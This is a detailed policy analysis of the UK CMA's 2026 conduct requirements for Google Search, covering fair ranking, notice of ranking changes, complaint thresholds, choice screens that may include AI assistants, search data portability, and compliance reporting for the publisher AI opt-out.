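Two policies drew the most detailed complaints. The Site Reputation Abuse Policy targets sites that host another company's content so that the content benefits from the host's good standing with Google, such as a newspaper carrying a coupon company's discount codes. One coupon provider said the policy had cost it more than 80% of its UK turnover. SafeSearch filters or blurs explicit material. Sellers of sexual wellness products said it restricted their pages but not those of Amazon and Boots, which sold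 the same or similar goods. They reported falls in traffic and sales of up to 20%.

Google defended both policies. It said the first stops sites from paying to rank higher, and the second protects children and gives adults a choice about what they see.

Some publishers also suspected favouritism, and a few thought Google had ranked Reddit higher after the two companies signed a data deal in February 2024. Google replied that its update favouring user-written content came out in November 2023, before the deal. That only partly answers the suspicion, because another update followed in August 2024. CMA staff had not checked the Reddit example, according to the CMA's *Search SMS* (2026), a summary of its February meeting with businesses.

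The CMA acknowledged that it had seen no direct evidence of unfair ranking decisions and had not audited Google's systems. It argued that distrust alone was discouraging investment, and that a binding rule could restore confidence even if Google's ranking stayed the same. Google called this a "tenuous theory" and pointed out that the specialised search firm the CMA had cited as affected by distrust had expanded into new products.

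Google's objection is strongest against the ban on discrimination, since the CMA could not show that any discrimination had occurred. It is weaker against the duties on notice and complaints, because a business loses time and money over an unexplained change even if Google had good reasons for making it.

As an alternative, Google offered to commit publicly to its existing fairness policies, hold an annual meeting with businesses and produce an annual report. The CMA rejected this, partly because Google could later rewrite the policies. A yearly meeting would also be too slow for a business already losing traffic.

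### What Google may not take into account

Under the final rule, Google must apply "objective and non-discriminatory criteria" when it ranks and presents unpaid results to people in the UK. The CMA prohibits it from considering whether a publisher:

- advertises on Google
- has another commercial or contractual arrangement with it
- has opted out of AI uses of its content
- has exercised contractual or statutory rights against it.

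So if the Gazette cancels its adverts or sues Google, its ranking should not change as a result. The third item also better protects publishers that opt out of AI answers, because it applies whether or not Google meant to punish them.

The list does not mention public criticism, and a newspaper that criticises Google in an editorial has not exercised a legal right against it. The general duty should still protect the newspaper, because the CMA's *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* tie ranking to relevance and quality, and an editorial about Google affects neither.

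The list is unchanged from January. A separate duty after it requires Google to treat its own services like those of other companies. In the final rule, the CMA corrected the "or" that joined the two in the draft to "and", which makes it clear that both apply.

Several businesses wanted a definition of "objective". Lovehoney Group, a sexual wellness retailer, predicted in its response, *CMA Consultation* (2026), that Google would interpret the rule "as narrowly as possible". It also asked for an explicit duty to apply the same criteria to different outside businesses, which would have addressed its complaint about Amazon and Boots. The CMA considered the plain meaning of "objective" clear enough and thought the existing wording covered the other factors. Lovehoney could still argue that its treatment is discriminatory, but only under the rule's general wording.

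The duty extends to links inside AI Overviews and AI Mode. In its response, *Consultation on a Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement for Google* (2026), the flight comparison company Skyscanner reports that it ranked second in the ordinary results for "flights from Exeter" but did not appear in the AI Overview, which recommended Google Flights. This would not necessarily break the rule, because the CMA accepts that Google may use technically different ranking in AI features. Google would, however, have to show that the criteria it used there were objective.

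Outsiders will struggle to check whether Google complies. As with the Publisher Requirement, the CMA proposed an independent audit in January and dropped the proposal in June. Google had said an outside auditor would be expensive and divert its staff, and had offered to audit itself under CMA supervision. The CMA chose instead to review Google's plans, internal policies and regular reports.

A publishers' representative quoted in Press Gazette's *CMA says Google rankings must be fairer and more transparent* objected that the CMA would judge processes "rather than ranking outcomes". This is a serious weakness in a rule meant to build trust, because Google's internal policies could be fair as written while its systems still put some sites at an unjustified disadvantage. Publishers would have no independent test to detect this.

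### Google's own services, adverts and page layout

Google must apply the same criteria to its own services as to equivalent services from other companies. How much this helps competitors depends on which part of the results page they object to.

| Part of the results page | Does the rule apply? |
|---|---|
| Unpaid links, images and videos, including in Top Stories and Discover | Yes, to their ranking and presentation |
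| Unpaid links inside AI Overviews and AI Mode | Yes, to their ranking and presentation |
| The position of a map, AI Overview or Google Flights box relative to unpaid results | Yes |
| The design of a map or Google Flights box, and which companies can appear in it | No |
| The order, design and amount of advertising | No |

Skyscanner tracks 7,656 flight-related queries in the UK. It found the Google Flights box above the first unpaid result for 61% of them, although Skyscanner was that first unpaid result for about 63%. It also said its prices were lower than those on Google Flights 74% of the time in January 2026. These are a competitor's own figures, and a box showing live prices may sometimes be more useful than a link. But Google would probably break the rule if it keeps the box at the top regardless of its usefulness, as Skyscanner alleges.

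Google can still build a box that only its own service can fill. Skyscanner argued that this gives Google an advantage even when the ranking criteria are equal, because a richer display attracts more clicks, which Google's systems may treat as a sign of relevance. The CMA accepted that such features could affect competition but preferred to address them later through sector-specific measures. It was also waiting for developments in an EU investigation of Google's treatment of its own services. Researchers quoted by the University of Exeter saw "definitional ambiguities" between fair ranking and self-preferencing, where a company favours its own products. For example, the rule covers the position of the Flights box but not the design that may help it rank there.

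Of 25 businesses that answered a CMA request for information, 15 wanted the rule to cover adverts too. Skyscanner reported that the top advert for a British user searching "flights to New York" was for a seaplane service in New York. The CMA left adverts out because their position depends partly on what advertisers bid, and because it had received few specific examples of unfair ad ranking. Google can therefore push unpaid results further down by adding adverts, as long as it ranks those results fairly among themselves and against its other features.

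Google worried that the rule would discourage it from launching improvements in the UK. According to the January notes, the ban on discrimination was not meant to prevent new features, and Google wanted this protection in the rule itself. It asked for an exemption that covered improvements as well as new features, and that it could extend just by notifying the CMA.

The CMA granted a narrower exemption. When Google launches a new feature, it can treat its own services differently from others' for up to six months, but only as far as testing requires. It needs the CMA's approval to do this for longer or when improving existing features. The publishers' representative in Press Gazette said six months gave Google "too much room". The exemption does not let Google favour advertisers or punish publishers that opt out. The greater risk is to companies like Skyscanner, since travellers could get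 used to a new Google service before equal treatment begins.

### Notice of changes

The January draft required "sufficient notice" of material changes to ranking, which the CMA took to mean at least 30 business days. The draft notes listed three kinds of material change: those that publishers could act on, those with a specific policy objective and those that Google made to comply with regulation. Google said the policy category was too vague. It said the regulatory category was hard to apply because a general improvement in quality might also help it comply with online safety law.

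The final rule has two categories, close to ones that Google suggested:

- An "actionable change" is one that publishers can respond to in order to avoid or reduce its effect on their ranking. Google must give 30 business days' notice.
- A "significant and explainable change" may cause large shifts in ranking, and Google can explain it, but publishers have no specific action to take. Google must give 15 business days' notice.

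The CMA would probably have put the Site Reputation Abuse Policy in the first category, because a newspaper could remove the hosted coupons. One example it gave of the second was BERT, a language model that Google introduced in 2019 to interpret queries.

The change matters most for core updates, the broad revisions of Google's ranking systems that businesses complained about at the February meeting. Google listed seven in 2024 and four in 2025. CMA staff told the meeting that Google would have to give 30 business days' notice of core updates. Under the final rule, Google may have to give only 15 for many of them, because publishers often cannot respond with a specific fix.

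Some respondents, including DMG Media and easyJet, wanted more notice of major changes, with suggestions of three to six months. Google argued that longer delays would expose people to spam and malware and hold back improvements. The CMA decided that extra notice was of limited use to publishers that could not act on it. This overlooks the evidence it received from businesses that sudden changes made staffing and financial forecasts difficult. With more notice, a company could adjust its budget even if it couldn't improve its ranking.

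The word "explainable" may leave a gap in the notice requirement. Google does not have to give notice of a large change if it cannot explain the change and publishers cannot act on it. Google might say this about more changes as AI does more of the ranking. The CMA will have some means of checking these claims, because Google's compliance reports must describe the changes it considered not to be material and give its reasons.

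Google must also publish "sufficient information" about how it ranks and presents results. It offered to publish its Fair Wholepage Composition Policy (an internal document on how it arranges the results page) and an explanation of how it presents results fairly in AI features. The CMA expects the information to be detailed enough for publishers to identify possible discrimination.

Google's main objection was that spammers would exploit the details. It gave the example of PageRank, a signal that rates a page partly by how many other sites link to it. Because this is widely known, some sites buy links to make themselves look more popular. Google catches them with other signals, which would stop working if Google revealed them.

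This is a good reason for keeping some signals secret, and the CMA largely accepted it. In the final notes, the CMA lets Google leave out anything that could help people manipulate results. The exception for commercially harmful information is the same as in the Publisher Requirement. After Google warned that naming likely offenders could lead to defamation claims, the CMA asked it to identify only the types of publisher affected, where possible. At the February meeting, some participants suggested giving fuller details only to verified publishers, but the CMA feared this would favour established sites over new ones.

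### Ways to object

Google already let publishers ask it to reconsider a "manual action", a penalty that its staff apply to a site. The CMA found that this process mainly let publishers report that they had fixed a problem, rather than argue that Google had misapplied a policy. Google rejected six requests from one publisher, whose case it cited as evidence that the process worked, and gave feedback on only one of them. It accepted the seventh, but lifted the penalty from only one of two sections of the publisher's site.

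The January draft would have created a process for complaints about the effect of Google's ranking policies on UK markets. Google would have summarised the complaints for the CMA at least every quarter. If the CMA thought a policy might be causing material harm, Google would have had to publish a report on the effects and any steps it proposed to take.

Google said it might have to record every complaint from a site that fell from second place to sixth. It also argued that assessing harm to markets was the regulator's job. The CMA agreed and removed the duty to publish a report. Google must still collect feedback on material changes, but it can disregard complaints that concern only one publisher's position relative to another's, or that simply oppose the purpose of the change.

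If at least 50 publishers give feedback within 30 business days of a change taking full effect, Google must send the details to the CMA, which can then discuss possible remedies with Google. easyJet (2026) supported an effective complaints process. Several respondents, including easyJet, wanted commercial harm to count as well as the number of complaints, but the CMA preferred a simple threshold.

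The threshold of 50 complaints is easier to meet when a change affects the whole web than when it damages a small industry. Lovehoney and nine other companies signed a joint submission about SafeSearch, but even if all ten had used the new process, they would have been 40 short. A large newspaper group could reach 50 more easily, because each of its titles counts separately. The CMA can still take up an issue without 50 complaints, including a policy that predates the rule. It planned to discuss specific policies with Google before the rule took effect, and Google offered to assess the effects of SafeSearch, the Site Reputation Abuse Policy and a recent update to Discover.

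The CMA now expects Google to give a substantive reply on manual actions within 14 business days, except in unusually complex cases. If Google's staff have removed a site from the index, Google must also offer an alternative way of settling the dispute, which it can do by extending its existing EU arrangement. DMG Media, Yelp and others wanted wider rights of appeal, but the CMA refused.

### Costs and benefits

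The CMA estimated that the draft would cost Google up to £15 million over five years. Up to £5 million of that was for making Google's existing fairness policies legally binding. The duties on transparency and complaints would each cost up to £1 million a year.

Google said the true cost would be considerably higher, and cited what it had paid for an independent monitor in one French case. It removed that figure from its published response, so outsiders cannot make the comparison. The CMA thought its June changes addressed the concern, partly because it would now do some of the analysis itself.

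The CMA calculated how large the rule's benefits would have to be to cover its costs, rather than estimating the benefits directly. Google claims, based on its own research, that businesses earn £8 in profit from Search and its adverts for every £1 they spend on advertising. The CMA multiplied this by Google's UK search advertising revenue of £10 billion to £20 billion to get a value of £80 billion to £160 billion. The rule's cost of about £3 million a year is roughly 0.004% of the lower figure.

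Google objected that this value included advertising, which the rule does not cover. The CMA replied that the necessary improvement would still be below 0.01% without advertising. That is probably right, but it shows only that a very small benefit would be enough, not that the rule will produce one.

The evidence on search engine optimisation, the work of making pages rank better, is more relevant. The CMA put UK spending on it at several billion pounds a year or more, so a saving of less than 0.1% would cover the cost of the transparency duty. Its sources are rough. One estimate of the worldwide market is $75 billion, while another, of UK spending on consultants alone, is £22.3 billion, which would be more than a third of the world total. Still, if six weeks' notice spares a few hundred companies an emergency rewrite of their websites, the duty could easily pay for itself. The case that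 the ban on discrimination brings benefits is weaker, because it depends on how much distrust was holding back investment and whether the rule reduces that distrust.

### A price comparison site loses half its visits

MoneySuperMarket, which compares insurance and energy prices, told the CMA that Google Search was a "critical channel" for reaching customers. Suppose a smaller, invented site called Tariff Heron compares broadband prices and gets 200,000 visits a month from Google. On 7 June 2027, Google announces an update that will favour pages with original testing over pages that mainly list prices. The rollout starts 15 business days later, on 28 June, and finishes on 9 July. Tariff Heron's visits fall to 100,000 a month.

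The site's owner can learn the aim of the update from Google's announcement, and perhaps that it affects comparison sites. The site's Search Console figures show which queries lost clicks. The owner won't learn which signals lowered the site's pages or how much weight Google gave them, although the options for responding depend on what caused the fall.

| Cause | Where Tariff Heron can complain | What it needs to show |
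|---|---|---|
| The general update | Google's feedback process, or the CMA | Harm to a UK market that the update's stated purpose does not explain |
| A penalty applied by Google's staff | Google's reconsideration process | Usually that it has fixed the problem, or why the penalty was wrong |
| Removal from the index by Google's staff | Reconsideration, then alternative dispute settlement | Why Google should restore the site |
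| Suspected discrimination | The CMA, or a court | Evidence that Google considered something the rule prohibits |

The general update caused Tariff Heron's loss of 100,000 visits, so the loss is not enough by itself. Tariff Heron might argue that comparison sites as a group now rank below the broadband companies' own pages, so fewer people compare prices and the companies have less reason to compete. Google would probably reply that it intended to lower pages that only list prices. Tariff Heron's better argument would be that the update also lowered comparison sites that do their own testing, which was not the update's purpose.

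Tariff Heron has until about 20 August to find 49 other publishers willing to give feedback. If only 12 do so, Google must still include the number and a summary in its next compliance report, but that report is not due until 17 July 2028 for a change made on these dates. Tariff Heron would do better to write to the CMA directly.

If Tariff Heron had also stopped advertising on Google in May, it might suspect retaliation. The timing alone would prove little, because the update affected many sites. Tariff Heron would have a stronger case if similar sites that kept advertising had held their positions. It could collect some of that evidence from public search results, but only the CMA could demand the internal records showing whether Google's systems had used advertising data.

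## Choice screens and moving search data

Tariff Heron has to accept Google's ranking because nearly all its potential customers search with Google. The last two January 2026 proposals, on choice screens and moving search data, are aimed at those customers.

The CMA has made only the data portability proposal binding. It rewrote the user choice proposal, consulted again from 23 September to 9 October, and published the responses on 26 October. It was still analysing them on 5 November, according to *CMA still weighing responses on Google search user choice rule* (Wraight, 2026). It appeared not to have made a decision by early December.

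### Why defaults matter

A default is the search service that a phone or browser uses until somebody changes it, and few people do. The CMA's *User Choice Conduct Requirement* (2026), the January consultation paper, reports that a large majority of Chrome users have Google as their default, whether on Android phones, Macs or iPhones. Changing the default in Chrome takes four to six steps. Android phone users have to change the search widget (the search bar on the home screen) separately.

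These figures alone cannot show whether people use Google out of inertia or preference, since many would choose it anyway. Since 2020 Google has voluntarily shown a choice screen to people in the UK setting up most new Android phones. A large majority have picked Google in every month since April 2020.

The CMA thought the existing screen was too weak to settle the matter. Google shows it only at setup and doesn't explain what a search service is, even though some people confuse search engines with browsers. In 2024, about 40% of the Android devices able to display the screen did so. 27% of Android users had owned their device for three years or more, which meant many users had seen the screen only once or twice.

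### Where and when people would choose

The January draft covered Android devices that come with Google's search app or widget, and Chrome on other devices where Google is the default.

| Where people search | Existing UK choice screen | January draft |
|---|---|---|
| Widget and Chrome on most Android devices | Yes, at setup | Yes |
| Widget and Chrome on Pixel, Google's own phones | No | Yes |
| Chrome on computers, iPhones and iPads | No | Yes |
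| Google's search app, and Circle to Search on Android | No | No |
| Other companies' browsers, such as Safari and Samsung Internet | No | No |

Suppose someone buys a Samsung phone and picks the search engine Ecosia. Searches from the widget and Chrome's address bar would then go to Ecosia. Google's search app would still use Google, and so would Samsung's browser unless the buyer changed its search engine too.

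People would not be able to skip the screen. They would see it when they first used a device or browser and then at least once a year, unless they had set up that device or browser in the previous six months. The CMA wanted the yearly screen to appear on a fixed date, with three months' notice to rivals so they could time their advertising.

It also wanted a "test-drive", letting people try a service for about two weeks before deciding whether to keep it. Other parts of the draft would make switching easier at any time. A single Android setting would change the default search engine in the widget and Chrome together. Rival services could check whether they were already someone's default, to avoid prompting people who had chosen them. If a browser extension changed the default, Google could ask people to confirm the change but could not invite them to switch back.

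Google accepted much of this in its response. It offered redesigned setup screens, including on Pixel phones and in Chrome on iPhones and Windows, as well as the single Android setting and the tool for rivals. Its main objection was that the package as a whole would overload and irritate people until they stopped paying attention. Google had also told the CMA that the yearly screen and the test-drive might force phone makers to produce special models for the UK. In January the CMA had seen no clear evidence of this, but it asked the manufacturers about it.

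The September version seems to partly meet Google's objection. Rijo (2026), in *Google faces 12-slot UK search choice screen open to AI assistants*, describes the yearly step as a small reminder. The test-drive would last at least a week.

### Who gets a place on the screen

In January the CMA suggested listing about 12 services. Google's existing Android choice screen shows the five most popular first, then up to seven others, with each group in random order. The CMA proposed something similar, with a short description of each service and a way to find any eligible service not shown.

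To qualify, a service would have to:

- search the web and handle the full range of things people use a search engine for
- work as people expect in the widget or address bar
- count as a general search service in the eyes of a significant proportion of UK users
- treat general search as a central part of what it offers and advertises.

The fourth condition could have been a problem for ChatGPT, which people use for much besides search. OpenAI (2026) called the proposals a positive step but wanted more precision. Rijo reports that OpenAI told the CMA the criteria were not forward-looking enough and pointed out that Google's own search service already runs on AI models.

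Guardian Media Group, the News Media Association and two other trade bodies disagreed, arguing that AI services should not appear on the screen because the CMA had left Gemini out of Google's designation. But the designation concerns where Google has entrenched power, not where people might go instead, and a new kind of service can be a real alternative to an old one. Two respondents made a more practical objection, that AI services would badly handle "navigational" queries, which are searches by people who just want to reach a particular site, such as their bank's.

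In September the CMA sided mostly with OpenAI, allowing AI assistants on the choice screen if they met the criteria, including technical and security requirements. Google had announced major changes to Search in May, and more people were using assistants to look things up. The CMA added a condition that every listed service credit publishers' content fairly and give people an easy way to reach it. This is an ingenious way to extend the attribution duty to OpenAI, on which the CMA cannot impose a conduct requirement because the company has no strategic market status.

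Under the January draft, Google would decide every six months which competitors qualified for the choice screen, and would have to send the CMA a copy of each rejection within five working days. Researchers at Shaping Competition in the Digital Age (SCiDA) liked the test-drive but worried about leaving such decisions to Google, particularly the number of services on the screen. DuckDuckGo, a rival search engine, supported the proposal but said it would succeed only if the design and the eligibility rules worked together.

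### Do choice screens change what people use?

The evidence so far suggests that choice screens reduce Google's market share, but only slightly. The CMA cites Decarolis, Li and Paternollo (2025), who found that the Android choice screens Google introduced across the European Economic Area in 2020 reduced its share by between 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points. In a field experiment, Allcott and colleagues (2025) asked Google users to choose a default search engine and gave them detailed instructions for setting it. Only 1.1% switched to Bing.

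In Russia, the local search engine Yandex gained market share after Android phones began showing a choice screen in 2017. Yandex was already well known there, which may explain much of the difference. DuckDuckGo's research suggested that a well-designed choice screen could cut Google's mobile share by about 20%. But DuckDuckGo would profit from such a screen, and its estimate is far above any effect researchers have measured in the EU.

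The design of a choice screen seems to affect how people choose. In an experiment by the European consumer organisation BEUC, people stopped to think when a screen first explained how search engines differ. Research by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, found that choice screens made people more confident in their decisions and helped them understand the options. Neither finding shows that many people would leave Google.

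The CMA said it would judge the choice screen by awareness and engagement rather than by switching, because people who consider the options and stay with Google have still made a choice. That is reasonable as far as consumers are concerned, but some of the benefits the CMA expects, such as rivals gaining enough users and data to improve, depend on people switching.

The CMA has one answer to this, from the US government's case against Google. The plaintiffs said that Google responded to the 2020 European choice screens by investing more, under the name "Go Big in Europe". If so, even a small threat of losing users can make Google try harder. But the source is one side's court filing, which doesn't show how much European users gained.

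By the CMA's calculation, few people would need to switch services for the choice screen's benefits to cover its costs. The CMA assumed that each showing takes 25 seconds, which costs about 14p of a person's time at the average wage. Extending the screen to Chrome on computers and Apple devices would cost Google and users up to £25 million over five years. The CMA valued a switch to a better-suited service at £149.10 a year. At that value, about 168,000 switches would cover the £25 million, or 42,000 in each of the four years that the screen would run. The CMA's published range is 30,000 to 50,000 a year, less than 0.5% of the devices that would newly show the screen.

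The calculation's weak point is the annual benefit of £149.10 per switch. This figure comes from Allcott and colleagues' estimate that a small sample of people using Microsoft's Edge browser valued having Bing rather than Google at $7.56 over two weeks. People who switch because of a choice screen probably have a weaker preference, as the CMA acknowledged. If the benefit were £15 a year, the screen would need 300,000 to 500,000 switches a year, which is more than 1% of the 15 to 25 million devices in the calculation. Researchers have found a switching rate of about 1% when people face the choice once, and that rate may not recur every year. However, the calculation also seems to count only one year of benefit per switch, although some people would stay much longer.

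All this evidence comes from screens listing traditional search engines, most of them little known. ChatGPT is a familiar name in the UK, as Yandex was in Russia. Including ChatGPT on the screen could therefore matter more than the reminders and test-drives, though nobody has tested this at scale.

### The searches that Google pays for

The largest gap in the proposal is that the new choice screen would not appear in Safari, where Google pays Apple to be the default search engine. An iPhone owner who never opens Chrome would therefore not see it. According to the CMA, people in the UK make more than two billion searches a month through Safari on iPhones, iPads and Macs where Google is the default. If Google handles roughly 10 to 20 billion UK searches a month, Safari accounts for at least a tenth of them.

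Google also pays phone makers and mobile networks to install its search service on Android devices and display it prominently. The January draft would leave those agreements in place, so a person could choose Ecosia on the choice screen and still find Google's search app on the phone.

In June 2025 the CMA identified two stronger measures: restricting agreements over defaults and giving rivals access to Google's underlying search data. Both were then at issue in the US case, so the CMA put off deciding how to approach them. The US court has since ruled on remedies but still allows Google to pay for default positions. In January 2026 the CMA said it was considering what the judgment meant for the UK.

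The CMA had a reason to wait, because an American ban on the payments might have changed Google's contracts with Apple without any action by the CMA. That reason is much weaker now that the American court has declined to stop the payments.

### Sending search data elsewhere

The data portability requirement deals with a much smaller problem. Google already has a transfer tool, the Data Portability API (application programming interface), through which other companies' software can request data from Google. The CMA found that firms that used the tool liked it but were reluctant to build products around it because they feared Google might withdraw it.

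Suppose someone joins a cashback scheme. The company running it asks them to connect their Google account and explicitly authorise the transfer of their search data. The company then requests the data through the API, and Google sends it securely. The company might use the searches to offer a discount on running shoes. The CMA also expects firms to offer tailored travel suggestions and other personalised deals.

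The CMA imposed the rule on 17 June 2026, and it has applied since 17 September. Under the CMA's *Google search data portability conduct requirement* (2026), Google must provide the tools free of charge to any third party that a UK consumer has authorised. People in the UK now have rights comparable to those of people in the EU, where the Digital Markets Act already required such a tool.

The rule places little burden on Google and gives other firms the certainty they asked for, but someone who used the tool in August would probably have noticed no change in September. Researchers at Shaping Competition in the Digital Age called the rule necessary and proportionate. They also wanted the CMA to be clearer about which data the rule covers and how it fits with data protection law.

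### What rival search engines still lack

A search engine improves by learning what large numbers of people search for and which results they click. The portability rule transfers data one person at a time, with that person's consent, and mostly to companies that want to sell them products or services. DuckDuckGo would need millions of people to authorise transfers before its records were comparable to Google's. The January package gives rivals little extra data and few extra customers unless the choice screen leads many more people to switch than earlier choice screens did.

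The Knight-Georgetown Institute (KGI), an American research centre, argued that the package would fail to promote open choices. KGI (2026) said choice screens and similar remedies had "failed on their own to alter market conditions in Europe". Which? was more favourable. It supported the broad eligibility criteria and, according to PPC Land's *Britain's watchdog aims for Google's AI*, called better choice screens a necessary first step. But it wanted Google to install the chosen service's own widget, whereas the draft would have let Google keep its widget on the home screen and send the searches to the chosen service.

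The CMA chose these measures first because it expected them to bring some of the quickest benefits. It was right about data portability, since the tool already existed, but the choice screen has been much slower. If the CMA imposes the choice screen at the end of December and keeps its proposed six-month implementation period, people may not see the new screen until the middle of 2027.

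## From consultation to binding rules: timetable, compliance and enforcement in practice

The CMA imposed the Publisher Requirement 18 weeks after proposing it, but it had started collecting evidence much earlier. According to its timetable, the CMA was already gathering information on possible rules while it investigated whether to designate Google. It met publishers on 28 January 2025, exactly a year before it published the draft. It also sent formal information requests to Google, OpenAI and some publishers, and relied on their answers in the draft.

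On 28 January 2026 the CMA published five documents totalling 224 pages and gave the public four weeks to comment. Halfway through, on 11 February, it held an online roundtable on the publisher proposal with 43 businesses, ten trade associations and one academic institution. The CMA's summary of the meeting, *Proposed Publisher CR Roundtable* (2026), reports that a few publishers warned that opting out of AI features would amount to leaving Search if those features took over more and more of the results page. One publisher wanted searchers to be able to turn the AI features off. The CMA answered that this was outside the aim of the rule and that it was not trying to stop Google from innovating.

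The CMA published the responses on 18 March and apparently kept adding late ones until May. Google (2026) also replied publicly on 18 March, in a blog post. It said it was now developing an opt-out from AI features in Search, which it had been "exploring" in January.

News publishers and their trade bodies submitted many of the responses, but Trainline, Skyscanner, Yelp, Microsoft and music publishers also responded. Two industry groups, the Chamber of Progress and CCIA, were closer to Google's position on several points. In its June decision, the CMA cites seven respondents only as "Anonymous" and a number, and it cites very few private individuals. The rule counts everyone with a website as a publisher, so respondents probably knew much more about Google's settings than most of the people it covers.

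### What outsiders could not see

The CMA kept talking to Google while it considered the responses. In these talks Google gave its confirmations about fine-tuning and page-level control. The CMA cites unpublished submissions for these confirmations, so publishers had no chance to question them before the decision, though the CMA was also meeting other companies then.

The published documents also have gaps. The law lets the CMA leave out commercial information if publishing it might significantly harm a firm's legitimate interests. The CMA marks each omission with empty brackets or gives a range instead of a figure. Some omissions are small, but others remove the reasoning that readers would most want to check. For example, the CMA says in its June decision that the wider costs of covering fine-tuning are "likely to be modest because", and the rest of the sentence is blank. Google gave two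 reasons why the page-by-page control would take longer, but only the first, extra engineering work, is public.

The CMA also redacted other responses. The one from Foxglove, a non-profit legal group that called enforceable obligations on Google "long overdue", is marked in its heading as redacted by the CMA.

### What the consultation changed

The table compares the January draft with the June decision, including changes to the notes and to the CMA's plans for supervision. The last column shows whose requests each change came closer to meeting.

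| Subject | January draft | June decision | Closer to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training of AI models inside Search | Not covered | Covered, including fine-tuning | Publishers |
| Control by folder and page | Expected in the notes | Required by the rule | Publishers |
| Retaliation | Ban on downranking and different display | Broader ban on penalties, with no UK limit | Publishers, mostly |
| Territory | Publishers with content available to Google users in the UK | AI output shown to people in the UK | Google |
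| Explanations | Detailed, with a list of products | Easy to follow, with no list | Google |
| Click quality | A score or labelled visits | Labelled visits | Both |
| Source links | "Sufficiently" attributed | Clear and accurate, allowing for design | Both, in part |
| Factual accuracy | Explanation and figures | Explanation only | Google |
| Independent audit | One at the start | None at the start | Google |
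| Compliance reports | Every six months | Two six-monthly reports, then yearly | Google |
| Time to comply | Six months | Six months, or nine for control by page | Google |

The consultation produced a broader rule with lighter supervision. More rows in the table favour Google, but the first two probably matter most to publishers because they determine what a publisher can withhold. Google's gains mainly concern how much it has to disclose and who checks its work.

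It is hard to say how much the public responses achieved on their own. At the February meeting, the CMA thought a control over fine-tuning was unnecessary. By June, many publishers had objected, and Google had said privately that the control was feasible. The objections gave the CMA a reason to reconsider, but the change would have been much harder to justify if Google had maintained that the control wasn't feasible. The CMA did not change its position on the largest questions. Publishers still have to opt out rather than in, Google still uses one crawler for search and AI, and the rule does not require payment.

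### When each duty applies

The CMA had proposed giving Google six months to comply. The Financial Times and two news trade bodies thought that was too long, since Google could build the main control on systems it already had. The CMA kept the six months for everything except page-level control, for which it accepted the nine months Google said it needed.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 3 June 2026 | The CMA imposes the rule |
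| By 3 July 2026 | Google sends the CMA its implementation plan and names the officer responsible for compliance |
| 3 December 2026 | The rule comes into force, except for control by page |
| 3 January 2027 | First compliance report due |
| 3 March 2027 | Control by page comes into force |
| 3 July 2027 | Second compliance report due |
| 3 July 2028 | First yearly report due |

Since 3 December, Google has had to offer every control except the page-level one, supply usage data, explain its use of content and credit its sources. It is also banned from retaliating and from getting round an opt-out.

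The CMA kept its January proposal that Google should give it an implementation plan within a month. The plan should describe Google's internal policies for complying, how Google will enforce them technically and who will oversee them. But the CMA only "expects" the plan, and the rule itself does not require it. The CMA also did not say that anyone else would see it.

### The audit that the CMA dropped

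In January the CMA proposed that Google commission and publish an independent audit of whether its controls worked as described. The auditor would have used adversarial testing, deliberately trying to make the controls fail. For instance, it might have opted out a page containing facts found nowhere else, then asked Google hundreds of questions that only that page could answer. If those facts appeared in an AI Overview, the control would have failed the test.

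The CMA recognised that an internal audit would be cheaper, but it preferred an outside auditor because publishers distrusted Google. Several respondents wanted independent checks to continue after the first audit. Google called a third-party audit inefficient and disproportionate, and said its own processes should be enough.

In June the CMA decided that the audit was unnecessary because Google would send it an implementation plan and regular reports. These meet the CMA's need for information but don't address the distrust that had justified the audit. A publisher that doubts Google's account of its own controls has little reason to be reassured by more reporting from Google, most of which may be confidential.

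Some of the proposal survives in weaker form. Google must explain in its reports how it has made sure that each control works, for which the CMA gives adversarial testing as an example. It must also disclose the methods and results of any audits it has carried out. If the CMA becomes concerned, it can still appoint a "skilled person", an outside expert who reports to it on a designated firm. An independent test would then come after something had apparently gone wrong, rather than before publishers started relying on the control.

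### What Google reports, and who can read it

Google has to appoint a Nominated Officer, who monitors its compliance and submits the reports. The officer must declare that they have taken reasonable steps to check that each report is complete and accurate. Under the CMA's *Publisher CR Compliance Reporting Notice*, a report must cover, among other things:

- how each control works, and what Google did to tell publishers about it
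- how many publishers used each control, and on how many sites or pages, for example
- which AI services Google launched or changed, and how the controls apply to them
- what Google did to avoid acquiring withheld content from other sources
- how far Google followed the CMA's Interpretative Notes
- what compliance concerns others raised, how Google investigated them and what it did next.

The first report will contain little evidence of how the rule works in practice, because it covers 3 June to 3 December 2026 and the rule is in force only on the last day of that period. The second report, due on 3 July 2027, will be the first to describe the rule's ordinary operation and the first to cover control by page. The CMA planned to wait 12 months before deciding on further action. That period ends on 3 June 2027, a month before the second report is due, so the CMA will have only the first report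 unless it asks Google for more information sooner.

In January, the CMA wanted details of any case in which a contract with Google affected a publisher's decision about using the controls. The final reporting notice does not require these details, so the CMA will have to request the contracts behind Google's AI deals separately.

The regulator also plans to collect its own evidence, such as how many links Google includes in AI answers and whether readers trust them. It will watch for changes that could make the rule less suitable, including wider use of AI agents.

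Publishers will see less of each report than the CMA does, and they will see it later. In January 2026 the CMA wanted Google to publish a non-confidential version of each report on the day it submitted the full one. The CMA now expects to read the report first and then tell Google, in a separate notice, what to publish, which could be only a summary. It has set no deadline for that notice, so the first public version could appear well after 3 January 2027.

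### Answers shown in the UK

Google had worried that the draft might apply even to a foreign publisher's content in answers shown abroad. The final rule covers only AI output shown to people in the UK, and the CMA accepts that Google can rely on the location a person's device reports. If the Gazette has withheld its pool investigation, Google should not show an AI Overview based on it to a Spanish tourist in Thornbeck, but the rule would not stop Google from showing one to a Thornbeck resident on holiday in Spain.

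This boundary works for grounding, which happens separately for each question. It is much less practical for training, because a model has the same parameters wherever people use it. Google would need a separate model for the UK if it wanted to train on a withheld article only for users abroad. The CMA pointed out that Google-Extended already works worldwide, and that Google could avoid some costs by complying more broadly than the rule requires. So the training part of the rule will probably protect publishers in other countries too, although it gives them no right to that protection.

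Google has also chosen to offer the new control outside the UK. *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* (Stan, 2026) reported on 4 June that the rollout would be global, but it is not clear whether every site owner outside the UK had access by early December.

When Google announced the setting, it said that sites that opt out "will not receive traffic or impressions from our generative AI features", and it did not limit this to any country. If the opt-out applies everywhere, a British newspaper with many American readers cannot leave AI answers in the UK and keep its links in those answers in the United States, which may discourage some publishers from using the setting. The rule would allow Google to offer a UK-only opt-out but does not seem to require one.

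The worldwide part is also voluntary, so the CMA could do little if Google later ignored opt-outs in the answers it shows in Canada.

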